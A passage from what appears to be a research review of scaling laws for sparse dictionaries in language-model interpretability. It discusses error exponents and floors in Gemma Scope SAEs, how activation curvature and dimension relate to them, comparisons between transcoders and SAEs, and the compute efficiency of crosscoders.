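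Curvature alone explains 98% of the variation in the exponent across layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. But neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent, so any smooth curve through the layers fits well. A cubic curve in depth alone explains 93% and 97%, respectively. For a harder test, Zaher and colleagues split the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted the exponents in each block from the other layers, excluding the block's immediate neighbours. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average.

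| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry predicts the held-out blocks clearly better than depth does, but depth is a weak baseline here. A polynomial in depth has to extrapolate into a block it was not fitted to, which polynomials do badly, while the geometric measurements come from the held-out layers themselves. After a flexible curve in depth had accounted for most of the variation, geometry could not predict the rest. The scores are also somewhat noisy. Removing the neighbouring layers from the training data should have made prediction harder, but the 9B score for dimension and curvature together rose from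 0.91 to 0.96.

Better evidence for the relationship is that it transfers between models. The coefficients for dimension and curvature that Zaher and colleagues fitted on the 2B model explain 93% of the variation in the 9B model, and those fitted on the 9B model explain about 98% in the 2B model. Grade (c), a single law for all dictionaries, would need this kind of result. But both models come from one family, their SAEs were trained with one recipe, and the target is always the residual stream. Zaher and colleagues list MLP outputs, which a transcoder has to predict, among the cases still to test.

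### Is it the exponent or the floor?

An exponent cannot be separated from a floor with only two widths. Gemma Scope has three or more widths at only six of its 68 layers (three layers in each model), and Zaher and colleagues fitted the full law with a floor at those six. Having so few of these layers is the study's main limitation, because the results there change how all the other fits should be interpreted.

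At the three layers of the 2B model, the exponents are 0.38 to 0.40 when the fit includes a floor and 0.12 to 0.23 when it is a straight line, so nearly all of the variation in the straight-line exponents comes from the floor. A fitted line is flatter where the floor makes up more of the error. From these numbers, we calculate that the floor accounts for about a third of the error of a 16,000-latent SAE at the layer with the least curvature, and almost two-thirds at the layer with the most. When curvature predicts the exponent at other layers, it may therefore be predicting mostly the floor, as Zaher and colleagues point out.

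Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also have higher floors. With three layers per model, this match would occur by chance one time in six in a single model and one time in 36 in both. Curvature and dimension rank the layers identically, so these fits cannot show which of them matters.

The floors also depend on how one treats the widest SAEs. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues discarded 19 of 212 data points that broke the expected pattern, for instance because error rose with width. Most were at the two largest widths, where the SAEs were the most undertrained. If the remaining wide SAEs were also undertrained, their errors are too high, and the fitted floors probably are too. The form with a floor scored better than three alternatives at five of the six layers on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters. One of those alternatives was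 a sum of two power laws, which has no floor.

### 150 artificial surfaces

Zaher and colleagues built surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could set independently. They started with a flat sheet of 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space and bent it by adding smooth waves of a chosen height. Of the 150 surfaces, 13 stayed exactly flat. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each surface, at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule.

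| Predictor | Share of variation explained: exponent | Share of variation explained: error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 82% | 23% |
| Wave height (curvature) | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

Dimension mostly determines how fast the error falls, and curvature mostly determines how much error remains at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat sheets almost perfectly, with an FVU below 0.00002.

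These figures leave out surfaces with six dimensions or fewer, because 32 active latents are enough to describe them locally, including their curvature. Close to any point, a surface with $d$ dimensions looks like a flat patch plus a small bend. The patch takes $d$ directions to describe, and the bend can take up to $d(d+1)/2$ more, one for each product of two coordinates. The total is up to 27 directions for six dimensions and 35 for seven. Curvature should cause error when there are more directions than active latents can cover. At the six Gemma layers, where the dimension is at least about 15, covering everything would take 135 latents or more, so an SAE with 50 active latents has to leave some of the bend out.

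In the abstract on the ICML site, Zaher and colleagues call this leftover error irreducible, which seems too strong. The bend that a flat patch misses is proportional to the square of the distance across the patch, and this distance shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. If $n$ latents spread evenly over a surface of $d$ dimensions, neighbouring latents are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, so the missed bend shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$ and the squared error as $n^{-4/d}$. With 20 dimensions the exponent would be 0.2, and halving the error would take 32 times as many latents. The error would fall slowly but have no floor, provided the encoder activates the right neighbours. In the conclusion of the full paper, Zaher and colleagues claim only that the leftover error falls slowly over the widths that researchers can train, and they leave open whether it persists at infinite width.

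### How should an SAE divide its latents?

Zaher and colleagues treat all the activations at a layer as one surface. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, individual features have their own surfaces (days of the week could form a circle, for example). The growth rates quoted earlier, for the error and for the number of discovered features, follow from dividing the latents optimally among these features.

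Let feature $i$ occur with probability $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on it fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n_i$ latents. The best allocation of $N$ latents minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the minimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, or moving a latent would help. The value of an extra latent for feature $i$ is $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

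$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of latents that the most common feature gets. The rarest feature that the SAE discovers gets a single latent. If $F$ is the number of discovered features, then $\kappa F^{-\gamma}=1$, so $F=\kappa^{1/\gamma}$. What happens next depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below one.

Suppose $\beta<\alpha$, so that $\gamma>1$. The sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ then approaches a constant however many features it includes, which means that the most common feature keeps a fixed share of all latents. Since $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $N$,

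$$F \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L \propto N^{-\beta}$$

The number of features the SAE discovers grows more slowly than its number of latents. The undiscovered features also add error, but that error falls faster than $N^{-\beta}$ and soon becomes negligible.

If $\alpha<\beta$, then $\gamma<1$ and the sum grows as $F^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying it by $\kappa=F^{\gamma}$ gives $N\approx F/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of discovered features is proportional to the number of latents, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For example, if $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, then $\gamma=0.8$ and the SAE uses about five latents per discovered feature at any width.

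In the less favourable regime, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ as an example, $\gamma=4/3$ and the number of discovered features grows as $N^{0.75}$. An SAE with 36,000 latents would discover about 1,000 features and use roughly 10,000 latents for the most common one. An SAE with 16 times as many latents (576,000) would discover 8 times as many features (about 8,000), use 160,000 latents for the most common one, and have a quarter of the loss.

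A single feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature forms a surface with a small $\beta$ and every other feature needs just one latent. With $\alpha=0.5$, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the most common one.

The theory gives two reasons for exponents to differ between layers. Features may become rare more quickly at one layer than at another, which changes $\alpha$, or they may have more complicated shapes, which changes $\beta$. In Brill's original theory, as Michaud and colleagues summarize it, $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the dimension of the surface. On the artificial surfaces, too, a higher dimension meant a smaller exponent. The theory does not by itself produce a floor, but a very small $\beta$ would look like one. With $\beta=0.05$,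 a fourfold increase in width reduces the loss by only 7%.

### Are real SAEs in the bad regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. They explored $\beta$ by training small SAEs on single artificial features. When the feature was a circle, SAEs with more latents did better, each latent covering a shorter arc, until they had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the improvement continued to at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss on one feature would take about a million times as many latents.

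The result changed when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be present more or less strongly. The SAEs then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The same thing happened with an L1 penalty and with JumpReLU. Michaud and colleagues think this the more realistic case, and call it probably the strongest argument against the bad regime. (The loss that levels off includes the sparsity penalty, so this isn't direct evidence of a floor in reconstruction error.)

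Their estimate of $\alpha$ is harder to use. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they activate and found that frequency falls with rank as a power of 0.57 to 0.74. From this they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their notation the power is $1+\alpha$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, at least over the ranks they examined. They also warn that latents may not correspond one to one with features. A second estimate, based on the exponents for how language models improve with size, ranges from 0.07 to 0.34.

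If thousands of latents crowded onto one simple surface, many of them would point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they checked closely, all of those neighbours were dead. SAEs on Inception-v1, an image model, had more latents with very close neighbours, though some may be duplicates. This is mild evidence against the bad regime for Gemma, but the test would not detect latents spread over a surface of many dimensions, where even a large number can stay far apart.

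### The part of the error that hardly shrinks

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself. They subtracted each reconstruction from its activation and measured how much of the difference a linear map (a single matrix multiplication) could predict from the activation. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

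A linear map is worth trying because it can find features that the SAE lacks. If the SAE has no latent for a rare feature, but that feature has its own direction in the activation, the map can recover it. Mistakes that arise inside the SAE, such as activating the wrong latent, depend on thresholds and should be harder for a linear map to predict. Engels and colleagues call the part of the SAE's error that the map can predict "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error."

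Linear maps predicted 15% to 72% of an SAE's error, with a smaller share for wider SAEs. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 16,000 latents and about 60 active per token had roughly equal amounts of linear and nonlinear error. Wider SAEs with about the same L0 had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error, even for individual tokens. If the pattern continues, no width will bring the error at this layer below about half of what it is at 16,000 latents.

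The nonlinear error was also roughly constant at layer 12 of the 2B model. At four other layers, two in each model, it fell somewhat with width, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there for a firm conclusion. Zaher and colleagues fitted floors at these same six layers, three in each model. The two layers where the error stayed roughly constant are the middle ones of each three, and the 9B model's middle layer also has the highest intrinsic dimension of its three.

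Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error ended with an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable by an automatic test. We would expect this if nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, though the gaps are small. Correcting either kind of error in the model's forward pass improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the correction, so nonlinear error also affects those predictions.

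### What could cause a floor?

Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor could come from unstructured noise in the activations. According to Zaher and colleagues, Gao's team trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, and the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with 0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. With an exponent of 0.04, a dictionary 64 times as wide reduces the error by 15%. If part of every activation were noise of this kind, its contribution to the error would look like a constant in any fit over a realistic range of widths.

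Engels and colleagues give a reason to doubt that noise in the activations explains the nonlinear error. They used an SAE's reconstructions as stand-ins for activations, because reconstructions are sums of known features. They then added random noise either to the stand-ins or to the SAE's output. Noise in the output mostly appeared as nonlinear error (a correlation of 0.90), while noise in the stand-ins hardly did (0.14). They conclude that the constant part of the error comes mainly from mistakes the SAE makes on features it has already learned. However, the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it works only if the stand-ins resemble real activations enough. Noise could still account for some of the linear error, because the fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear part.

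Curved features would produce such mistakes even without noise. An SAE that represents a curved feature with a few straight directions has learned the feature, but still gets its position slightly wrong. The artificial surfaces show that curvature can cause this kind of error, and the ordering of the six Gemma floors is consistent with this explanation.

Another possible cause is the encoder, which chooses the latents in a single pass and may choose badly. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of the 9B model by keeping each SAE's decoder and replacing its encoder with a slower search that picks latents one after another, with the same number active on each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A weak encoder therefore explains little of the constant error in these dictionaries. The test doesn't show whether training with a stronger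 encoder from the start would have produced a better decoder.

Insufficient training could also produce an apparent floor, and it affects both Gemma studies because they use Gemma Scope. Its SAEs with a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of the 60 billion that Zaher and colleagues estimate they needed. The artificial surfaces avoid this problem, but they are far simpler than a language model's activations. Training wide SAEs to convergence at several layers would show how much of the floor remains.

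Whether the differences between layers carry over from SAEs to transcoders depends partly on their cause. Noise and curvature are properties of the target, and a transcoder has a different target from an SAE. A limit that came from the encoder would be more likely to carry over.

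## Do the laws hold for single-layer transcoders?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a fitted law for how a single-layer transcoder's error depends on width or training compute. Several groups have trained transcoders at two or more widths, but to study the latents or trace a model's computation rather than to measure scaling. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from comparisons with SAEs at a fixed width.

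### What changes when the target is an MLP's output

No one has measured most of what follows. It is reasoning from how the two tasks differ.

An SAE with a direct linear path from its input to its output would need no latents, because the identity matrix copies the input perfectly. In a transcoder, the same path can reproduce only the linear part of the MLP, so the latents still have to supply the rest.

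The tasks also differ as $k$ approaches $d$, the dimension of the model. An SAE's task becomes trivial, as in Gao's experiments on GPT-2 small, because the strengths it needs are linear functions of its input. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) restricts the SAE law to $k$ that is small relative to $d$. In a transcoder, the required strengths are nonlinear functions of the MLP's input, but a fixed set of active latents, however large, gives only a linear map plus a constant. The transcoder needs different latents for different inputs to approximate the nonlinear function, so width should still matter even at large $k$.

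Suppose the input is a single number, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the MLP squares it. An SAE can reconstruct this input perfectly with two latents, one for positive numbers and one for negative. A transcoder can only approximate the square with joined straight segments. With $m$ equal segments, its FVU is $m^{-4}$, so one segment gives 1, which is no better than predicting the mean, two give 0.0625, and four give 0.0039.

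The error falls much more slowly when the inputs vary along more dimensions. If the inputs lie on an $s$-dimensional surface and the number of patches grows in proportion to the width $n$, the squared error falls as $n^{-4/s}$. This is the same rate as for an SAE fitting a curved surface with flat patches.

An SAE doesn't have this extra error because it doesn't have to imitate a function. The slowest-falling part of the error dominates at large widths, so the extra error could lower a transcoder's exponent but not raise it. However, the exponent also depends on how strongly the MLP writes its rarer features, and that can favour the transcoder, as in the earlier example with exponents of 0.2 and 0.3. A real MLP is also a sum of several thousand neurons rather than an arbitrary smooth function, so latents that line up with those neurons could approximate it much better than generic patches.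 We therefore can't tell from the objective which dictionary should have the larger exponent.

The floor is equally hard to predict. An MLP's input fully determines its output, so a transcoder could in principle predict all of the output. But the MLP also processes any noise in the input. The floor may be lower than for an SAE on the residual stream if the neurons block weak signals, because the output will then be cleaner than the input. It may be higher if many neurons respond weakly to the noise, because their combined output will be hard to build from a few latents.

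At $k=1$ the two tasks are alike again, because neither an SAE nor a transcoder would have an error floor if its width were unlimited. Each could bring its error towards zero by using a separate latent for each tiny region of inputs. This works for the transcoder because the MLP is continuous.

An experiment in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) supports the point about large $k$. They trained ordinary MLPs, with no sparsity rule, to imitate the layer-17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons and works in 2,560 dimensions. The imitation had an FVU of 0.152 with 1,280 neurons, and still 0.023 with 10,240, four times the model's dimension. An SAE with that many unrestricted latents could copy its input exactly. The widest imitation could also have reached zero error by duplicating the original's weights, but training didn't achieve this.

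A line through those two errors has a slope of 0.91 on log-log axes, far steeper than any reported for SAEs. The slope isn't a transcoder exponent, because every neuron was available on every token and each neuron was more complex than a transcoder latent. The line also can't describe the best possible error at larger widths, because that error is already zero at 10,240 neurons.

### Transcoders against SAEs at a fixed width

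Dunefsky and colleagues trained ReLU transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B. The transcoders computed the MLP's output from its input, while the SAEs reconstructed the output from the output itself. They then substituted each dictionary for the MLP and measured how much worse the language model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. But because compute was limited, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They varied the L1 penalty but not the width, so their results show how prediction quality depends on sparsity but can't be used to estimate a scaling exponent for width.

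Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used TopK instead and trained each dictionary on 8 billion tokens. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

They added it because, around any one input, a transcoder with $k$ active latents acts as a linear map of rank at most $k$, whereas the MLP's linear approximation there has a much higher rank. $W_{\text{skip}}$ supplies a full-rank linear map and, on Gemma 2 2B, adds less than 1% to the number of weights in a transcoder with 131,072 latents.

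For Pythia 160M, they report how much of the variance in the MLP's output each dictionary explained. The table converts their figures to FVU. They don't state which width and $k$ these figures are for.

| Layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.097 |
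| 10 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 0.112 |

All three dictionaries have the same target, so their errors are comparable. Beyond layer 0, the plain transcoder's error is 7% to 21% higher than the SAE's, which might be expected because the SAE's input is the target itself. Adding the skip path brings the transcoder's error below the SAE's. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites the same work for the view that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that a skip connection fixes this.

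At layer 4, the skip path halves the transcoder's error. If error fell with width at a local slope of 0.1, which is typical of SAEs, a plain transcoder would need to be about a thousand times as wide for the same reduction. A skip transcoder could also have a different exponent and floor, because the linear path removes part of the error that the latents would otherwise reduce. A scaling law for transcoders would therefore have to specify whether they have a skip path.

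Paulo and colleagues compared the three types at widths of 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128 (only 32 and 64 at the middle width). At every width, skip transcoders harmed the language model's predictions less than the other two types did, and their latents were easier to explain. But the comparison plots the increase in the model's loss, not FVU, and exact numbers for Pythia 160M are available only at the narrowest width:

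| $k$ | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The plain transcoder did more damage after $k$ doubled, although more active latents should have helped, so one of those two runs may have gone wrong. Paulo and colleagues also report results for the larger widths, but on other language models, so we can't separate the effect of width from that of the model. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B explained only 17% to 22% of the variance, compared with 67% to 82% for skip transcoders. SAEs that reconstruct their own input this badly were probably poorly trained, so the gap is weak evidence about how the two architectures compare.

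Dunefsky's plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs, while those of Paulo and colleagues were slightly worse. The two studies used different sparsity rules and tuned the learning rate differently, and either could explain the different results. The higher error of Paulo and colleagues' transcoders didn't make their latents less interpretable. On Pythia 160M with $k=32$, a language model given a description of a latent judged where it activated with 85.4% accuracy for transcoders and 74.6% for SAEs.

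A transcoder's encoder can have an advantage over an SAE's. An SAE that receives the MLP's output has to infer which vectors were added together to produce it, while a transcoder receives the input from which the MLP computed the strengths of those vectors. This may explain why the transcoder beat the SAE in *Sparse Transformer*. The transcoder did not need to match the MLP's number of active neurons to win. The MLP kept 8 neurons active on each token, and some of the winning transcoders had 4 or 16 active latents.

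### Why an SAE's FVU and a transcoder's can't be compared directly

Most published SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, and comparing their FVU with a transcoder's is misleading. If an MLP's output has a variance of 5 and a skip transcoder has an average squared error of 1, the transcoder's FVU is 0.20. As Paulo and colleagues point out, adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns the transcoder into a dictionary that predicts the residual stream after the MLP, which is $x+y$. The error stays the same because $x$ appears in both the target and the prediction. But if the residual stream has a variance of 100, the FVU falls to 0.01.

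An SAE on that residual stream with an FVU of 0.10 would look twice as good as the transcoder on the first calculation and ten times as bad on the second. The exponent and the floor's share of the error are better quantities to compare because the denominator doesn't affect them, though both still depend on how hard the target is as well as on the method.

Reconstructions with equal FVUs can also damage the language model's predictions by different amounts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found that SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs had similar FVUs, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently did more damage. This makes sense because the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, while an MLP's output is only one addition to it.

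Even two transcoders for the same layer may have different targets. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders predict the MLP's output after a further normalization step that rescales its coordinates. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that their FVUs for Gemma 3 4B are measured against a different target from Gemma Scope 2's.

Even among transcoders with the same target, a lower FVU doesn't guarantee a better substitute for the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one transcoder from random initial weights and another whose encoder started from the directions of the MLP's neurons, both with 32 active latents. The first had the lower FVU (0.195 compared with 0.209) but changed the model's predictions more (KL divergence of 1.29 compared with 1.16). These two transcoders don't fit the power law between damage and reconstruction error that Gao and colleagues found for SAEs.

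### What transcoders of several widths show

The largest public collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. It covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and uses JumpReLU with a penalty that pulls L0 towards a target. At four layers in each model, the transcoders come in three widths and three target L0s, with and without a skip path. McDougall and colleagues plot FVU against L0 to show that the skip path helps, but don't tabulate error by width.

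| Subject model | Transcoder widths | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768, 65,536, 131,072 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Gemma 3, four layers in each of five models | About 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 | Targets of 10, 50, 150 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Five widths, from about 32,000 to 1 million | 32, 64, 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 32,000 and 131,000 | 52 and 53 (measured) |

Other sets have only one width. The Qwen3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, all have 163,840 latents.

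None of the papers on these transcoders reports FVUs for two widths at the same L0, so we can't calculate even a two-point exponent. The Llama pair's L0 values differ by only 2%, so their FVUs would allow it, but two points would establish little. With a fourfold difference in width, an exponent of 0.10 means the wider dictionary has 13% less error. If the two measured errors were off by 2% in opposite directions, the estimated exponent would shift by almost 0.03.

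There is a little more evidence on sparsity. Two of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, most likely both with 262,144 latents, had FVUs of 0.195 at $k=32$ and 0.166 at $k=64$, so doubling $k$ reduced the error by 15%. Two Gemma Scope 2 transcoders at the same layer had FVUs of 0.156 and 0.106 at L0s of about 47 and 154, or a 20% reduction per doubling of L0. The SAE law for GPT-4 gives an 11% reduction between $k=32$ and $k=64$ at 262,144 latents. Extra active latents may therefore help transcoders more than SAEs, but differences between the subject models could also explain the gap.

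Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the training at each of their five widths with a different random seed and report which latents recurred. At $k=64$, the number of recurring latents rose from 9,800 in the narrowest transcoder to 22,000 in the widest. A 32-fold increase in width produced only 2.2 times as many recurring latents, or growth of about $n^{0.23}$. For most widths, more than half of the recurring latents closely matched a single MLP neuron. The MLP has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting positive and negative activations separately, so the number of such latents is limited. The residual stream has no comparable set of neurons for an SAE's latents to match.

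Error may keep falling beyond 20,480 latents, since a latent can reduce error without recurring in another run. The number of recurring latents also depends on the sparsity rule. At 262,144 latents, JumpReLU produced 67,000 recurring latents and TopK about 21,000.

The widest of these transcoders were also probably undertrained. Every TopK run lasted 15,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that wider GPT-4 SAEs needed more training tokens. If the same rate of increase applied to transcoders, the widest would need almost ten times as many tokens as the narrowest. In a transcoder with 262,144 latents, the latents that matched no neuron typically stayed fairly close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. An exponent fitted to these runs would probably understate the benefit of width.

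Dead latents would also distort the fit. With JumpReLU, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted 263,000 active latents in a transcoder with 524,000 latents and 262,000 in one with a million. Doubling the width added no active latents, so the error would probably level off there regardless of the MLP. They counted over only about 200,000 tokens, though, so some of the inactive latents may be rare rather than dead. In six of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262,000 latents, between 63% and 81% of latents were alive. If only 67% were alive at that width and all were alive at 16,000, a true exponent of 0.15 would be measured as 0.13.

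Despite these problems, Gemma Scope 2 already contains most of what a direct test needs. It includes SAEs on MLP outputs at the same four layers as the transcoders, with the same three widths and the same L0 targets. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the models, lists both kinds. If every combination is available, the base models have 180 SAEs, 180 plain transcoders and 180 skip transcoders, all with an MLP's output as the target. Researchers could measure each one's FVU and actual L0 without training anything. The fits would be imprecise, because each layer has only nine dictionaries of each type to fit the joint law's six coefficients, but they would be enough for a first comparison of exponents between SAEs and transcoders.

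## Do the laws hold for crosscoders that span many layers?

Unlike single-layer transcoders, crosscoders have a published scaling experiment. Lindsey and colleagues measured how a crosscoder's loss changes with width and training compute, and ran the same sweep on separate SAEs. They describe the work as preliminary, and their text gives no exponents or loss floors, so we know roughly how far apart the two curves are but not whether they have the same slope.

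### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model, and compared it with 18 SAEs, one for each layer. They normalized each layer's activations separately, so that every layer counted about equally in the loss. They kept the L1 coefficient fixed, varied the number of latents and training steps, and picked the best number of latents at each compute budget.

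A latent in this crosscoder has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors, so training it takes 18 times as much compute as training an SAE latent on the same number of tokens. A crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes as much compute as 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each, or 1.8 million in total. Splitting 100,000 latents across the 18 SAEs, about 5,600 each, would take one eighteenth of that compute. The crosscoder is therefore as compute-efficient as the SAEs only if each of its latents replaces 18 SAE latents.

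The outcome depended on what was held equal:

- **Total width.** With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had substantially lower loss.
- **Compute.** At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.
- **Active latents over the whole model.** The crosscoder had a much better trade-off between squared error and L0, when each of its latents counted once and the L0s of the 18 SAEs were added together.

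The first result is unsurprising, since an ideally trained crosscoder can't do worse than a stack of SAEs with the same total width. The size of the advantage would be informative, but the text gives no number for it.

### What the sparsity penalty counts

The losses can be compared fairly only because the L1 penalty that Lindsey and colleagues used sums a latent's decoder norms over all layers. If one crosscoder latent replaces 18 SAE latents, one per layer, that represent the same concept, and keeps their activations and decoder norms, the total penalty stays the same. The only effect of merging them is to free 17 latents to represent something else.

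Under the alternative penalty, which uses the joint length of all the decoder vectors, merging would also cut the penalty. A crosscoder could then have a lower loss than the SAEs without reconstructing anything better.

The choice also affects how many layers a latent writes to. If a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 at one layer, adding a second of length 0.1 at another layer increases the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005. The joint form therefore barely penalises weak decoder vectors at many layers, so it is poorly suited to finding features specific to one layer. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, so their crosscoder achieved its better trade-off between squared error and whole-model L0 without the joint form, which favours that trade-off.

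With the sum, the penalty approximates the number of active latent-layer pairs, so a latent that writes to nine layers counts about nine times. The loss therefore measures how sparsely the dictionary describes a typical layer, whereas the whole-model L0 measures how sparsely it describes all the layers together.

### How redundancy explains the results

A simple model connects the three results. Suppose each feature persists through $s$ of the 18 layers, and an SAE needs one latent for it at each of those layers. The stack of SAEs then needs $s$ latents per feature, while the crosscoder needs one. To represent the same features, the crosscoder uses $1/s$ as many latents, both in total and active at once, but takes $18/s$ times as much compute.

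If $s = 9$, the crosscoder needs a ninth as many latents as the SAEs and twice the compute, which matches the measured factor of two. This is only a rough estimate of how long features persist, because it assumes that both methods train on the same number of tokens and that the crosscoder finds every shared feature. In this model, the crosscoder needs more compute than the SAEs unless every feature persists through the whole network, in which case the two tie.

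The crosscoder's latents are consistent with a mix in which some persist across only a few layers and others across many. In a random sample of 50, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. The length fell gradually more often than suddenly, and many latents kept substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers. Each latent's decoder direction was much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but it drifted even where the vector stayed long.

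Training separate SAEs and then grouping latents that activate on the same tokens could, in principle, achieve the same consolidation. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because SAE training is partly random and two SAEs may divide the same concepts differently.

### Cheaper crosscoders

If many features last for only a few layers, a full crosscoder uses compute on connections it hardly needs. Lindsey and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving each latent a window of $K$ neighbouring layers to read and write. With $K = 1$ this is a stack of SAEs, and with $K = 18$ it is the full crosscoder. The loss changed roughly linearly with $K$, although they had hoped that some intermediate window would give most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute. A crosscoder with windows performed about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute. For example, 100,000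 latents with a six-layer window take as much compute to train as 33,000 full ones, and by this result would perform about as well. Features seem to have no typical span that a window could match.

A weakly causal crosscoder, whose latents read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, was slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs and slightly more compute-efficient than the full crosscoder. It needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to reach the same loss.

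We can check these two findings against each other by counting vectors. A weakly causal latent has one encoder vector and, if the latents are spread evenly over the 18 layers, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. In the table, we use a full crosscoder latent as the unit and assume equal training tokens.

| Dictionary | Vectors per latent | Latents for the same loss | Compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
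| Full crosscoder | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 10.5 | 3–4 (measured) | 0.9–1.2 |
| Separate SAEs | 2 | About 9 | About 0.5 (measured) |

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the weakly causal crosscoder is about as compute-efficient as the full one. Each of its latents takes 3.4 times less compute but is three to four times less useful, so the two differences roughly cancel.

The ranking could change with code like that of Gao and colleagues, which skips inactive latents and so needs very little compute for the decoder. Most of a weakly causal latent's compute goes to its decoder vectors, so it would then need about as much compute as an SAE latent. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that weakly causal crosscoders might then beat separate SAEs on compute. A full crosscoder would not benefit in the same way, because its encoder alone is still 18 times as large as an SAE's. Compute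 laws measured with different implementations could therefore give different rankings of the three dictionaries.

### Are the exponents the same?

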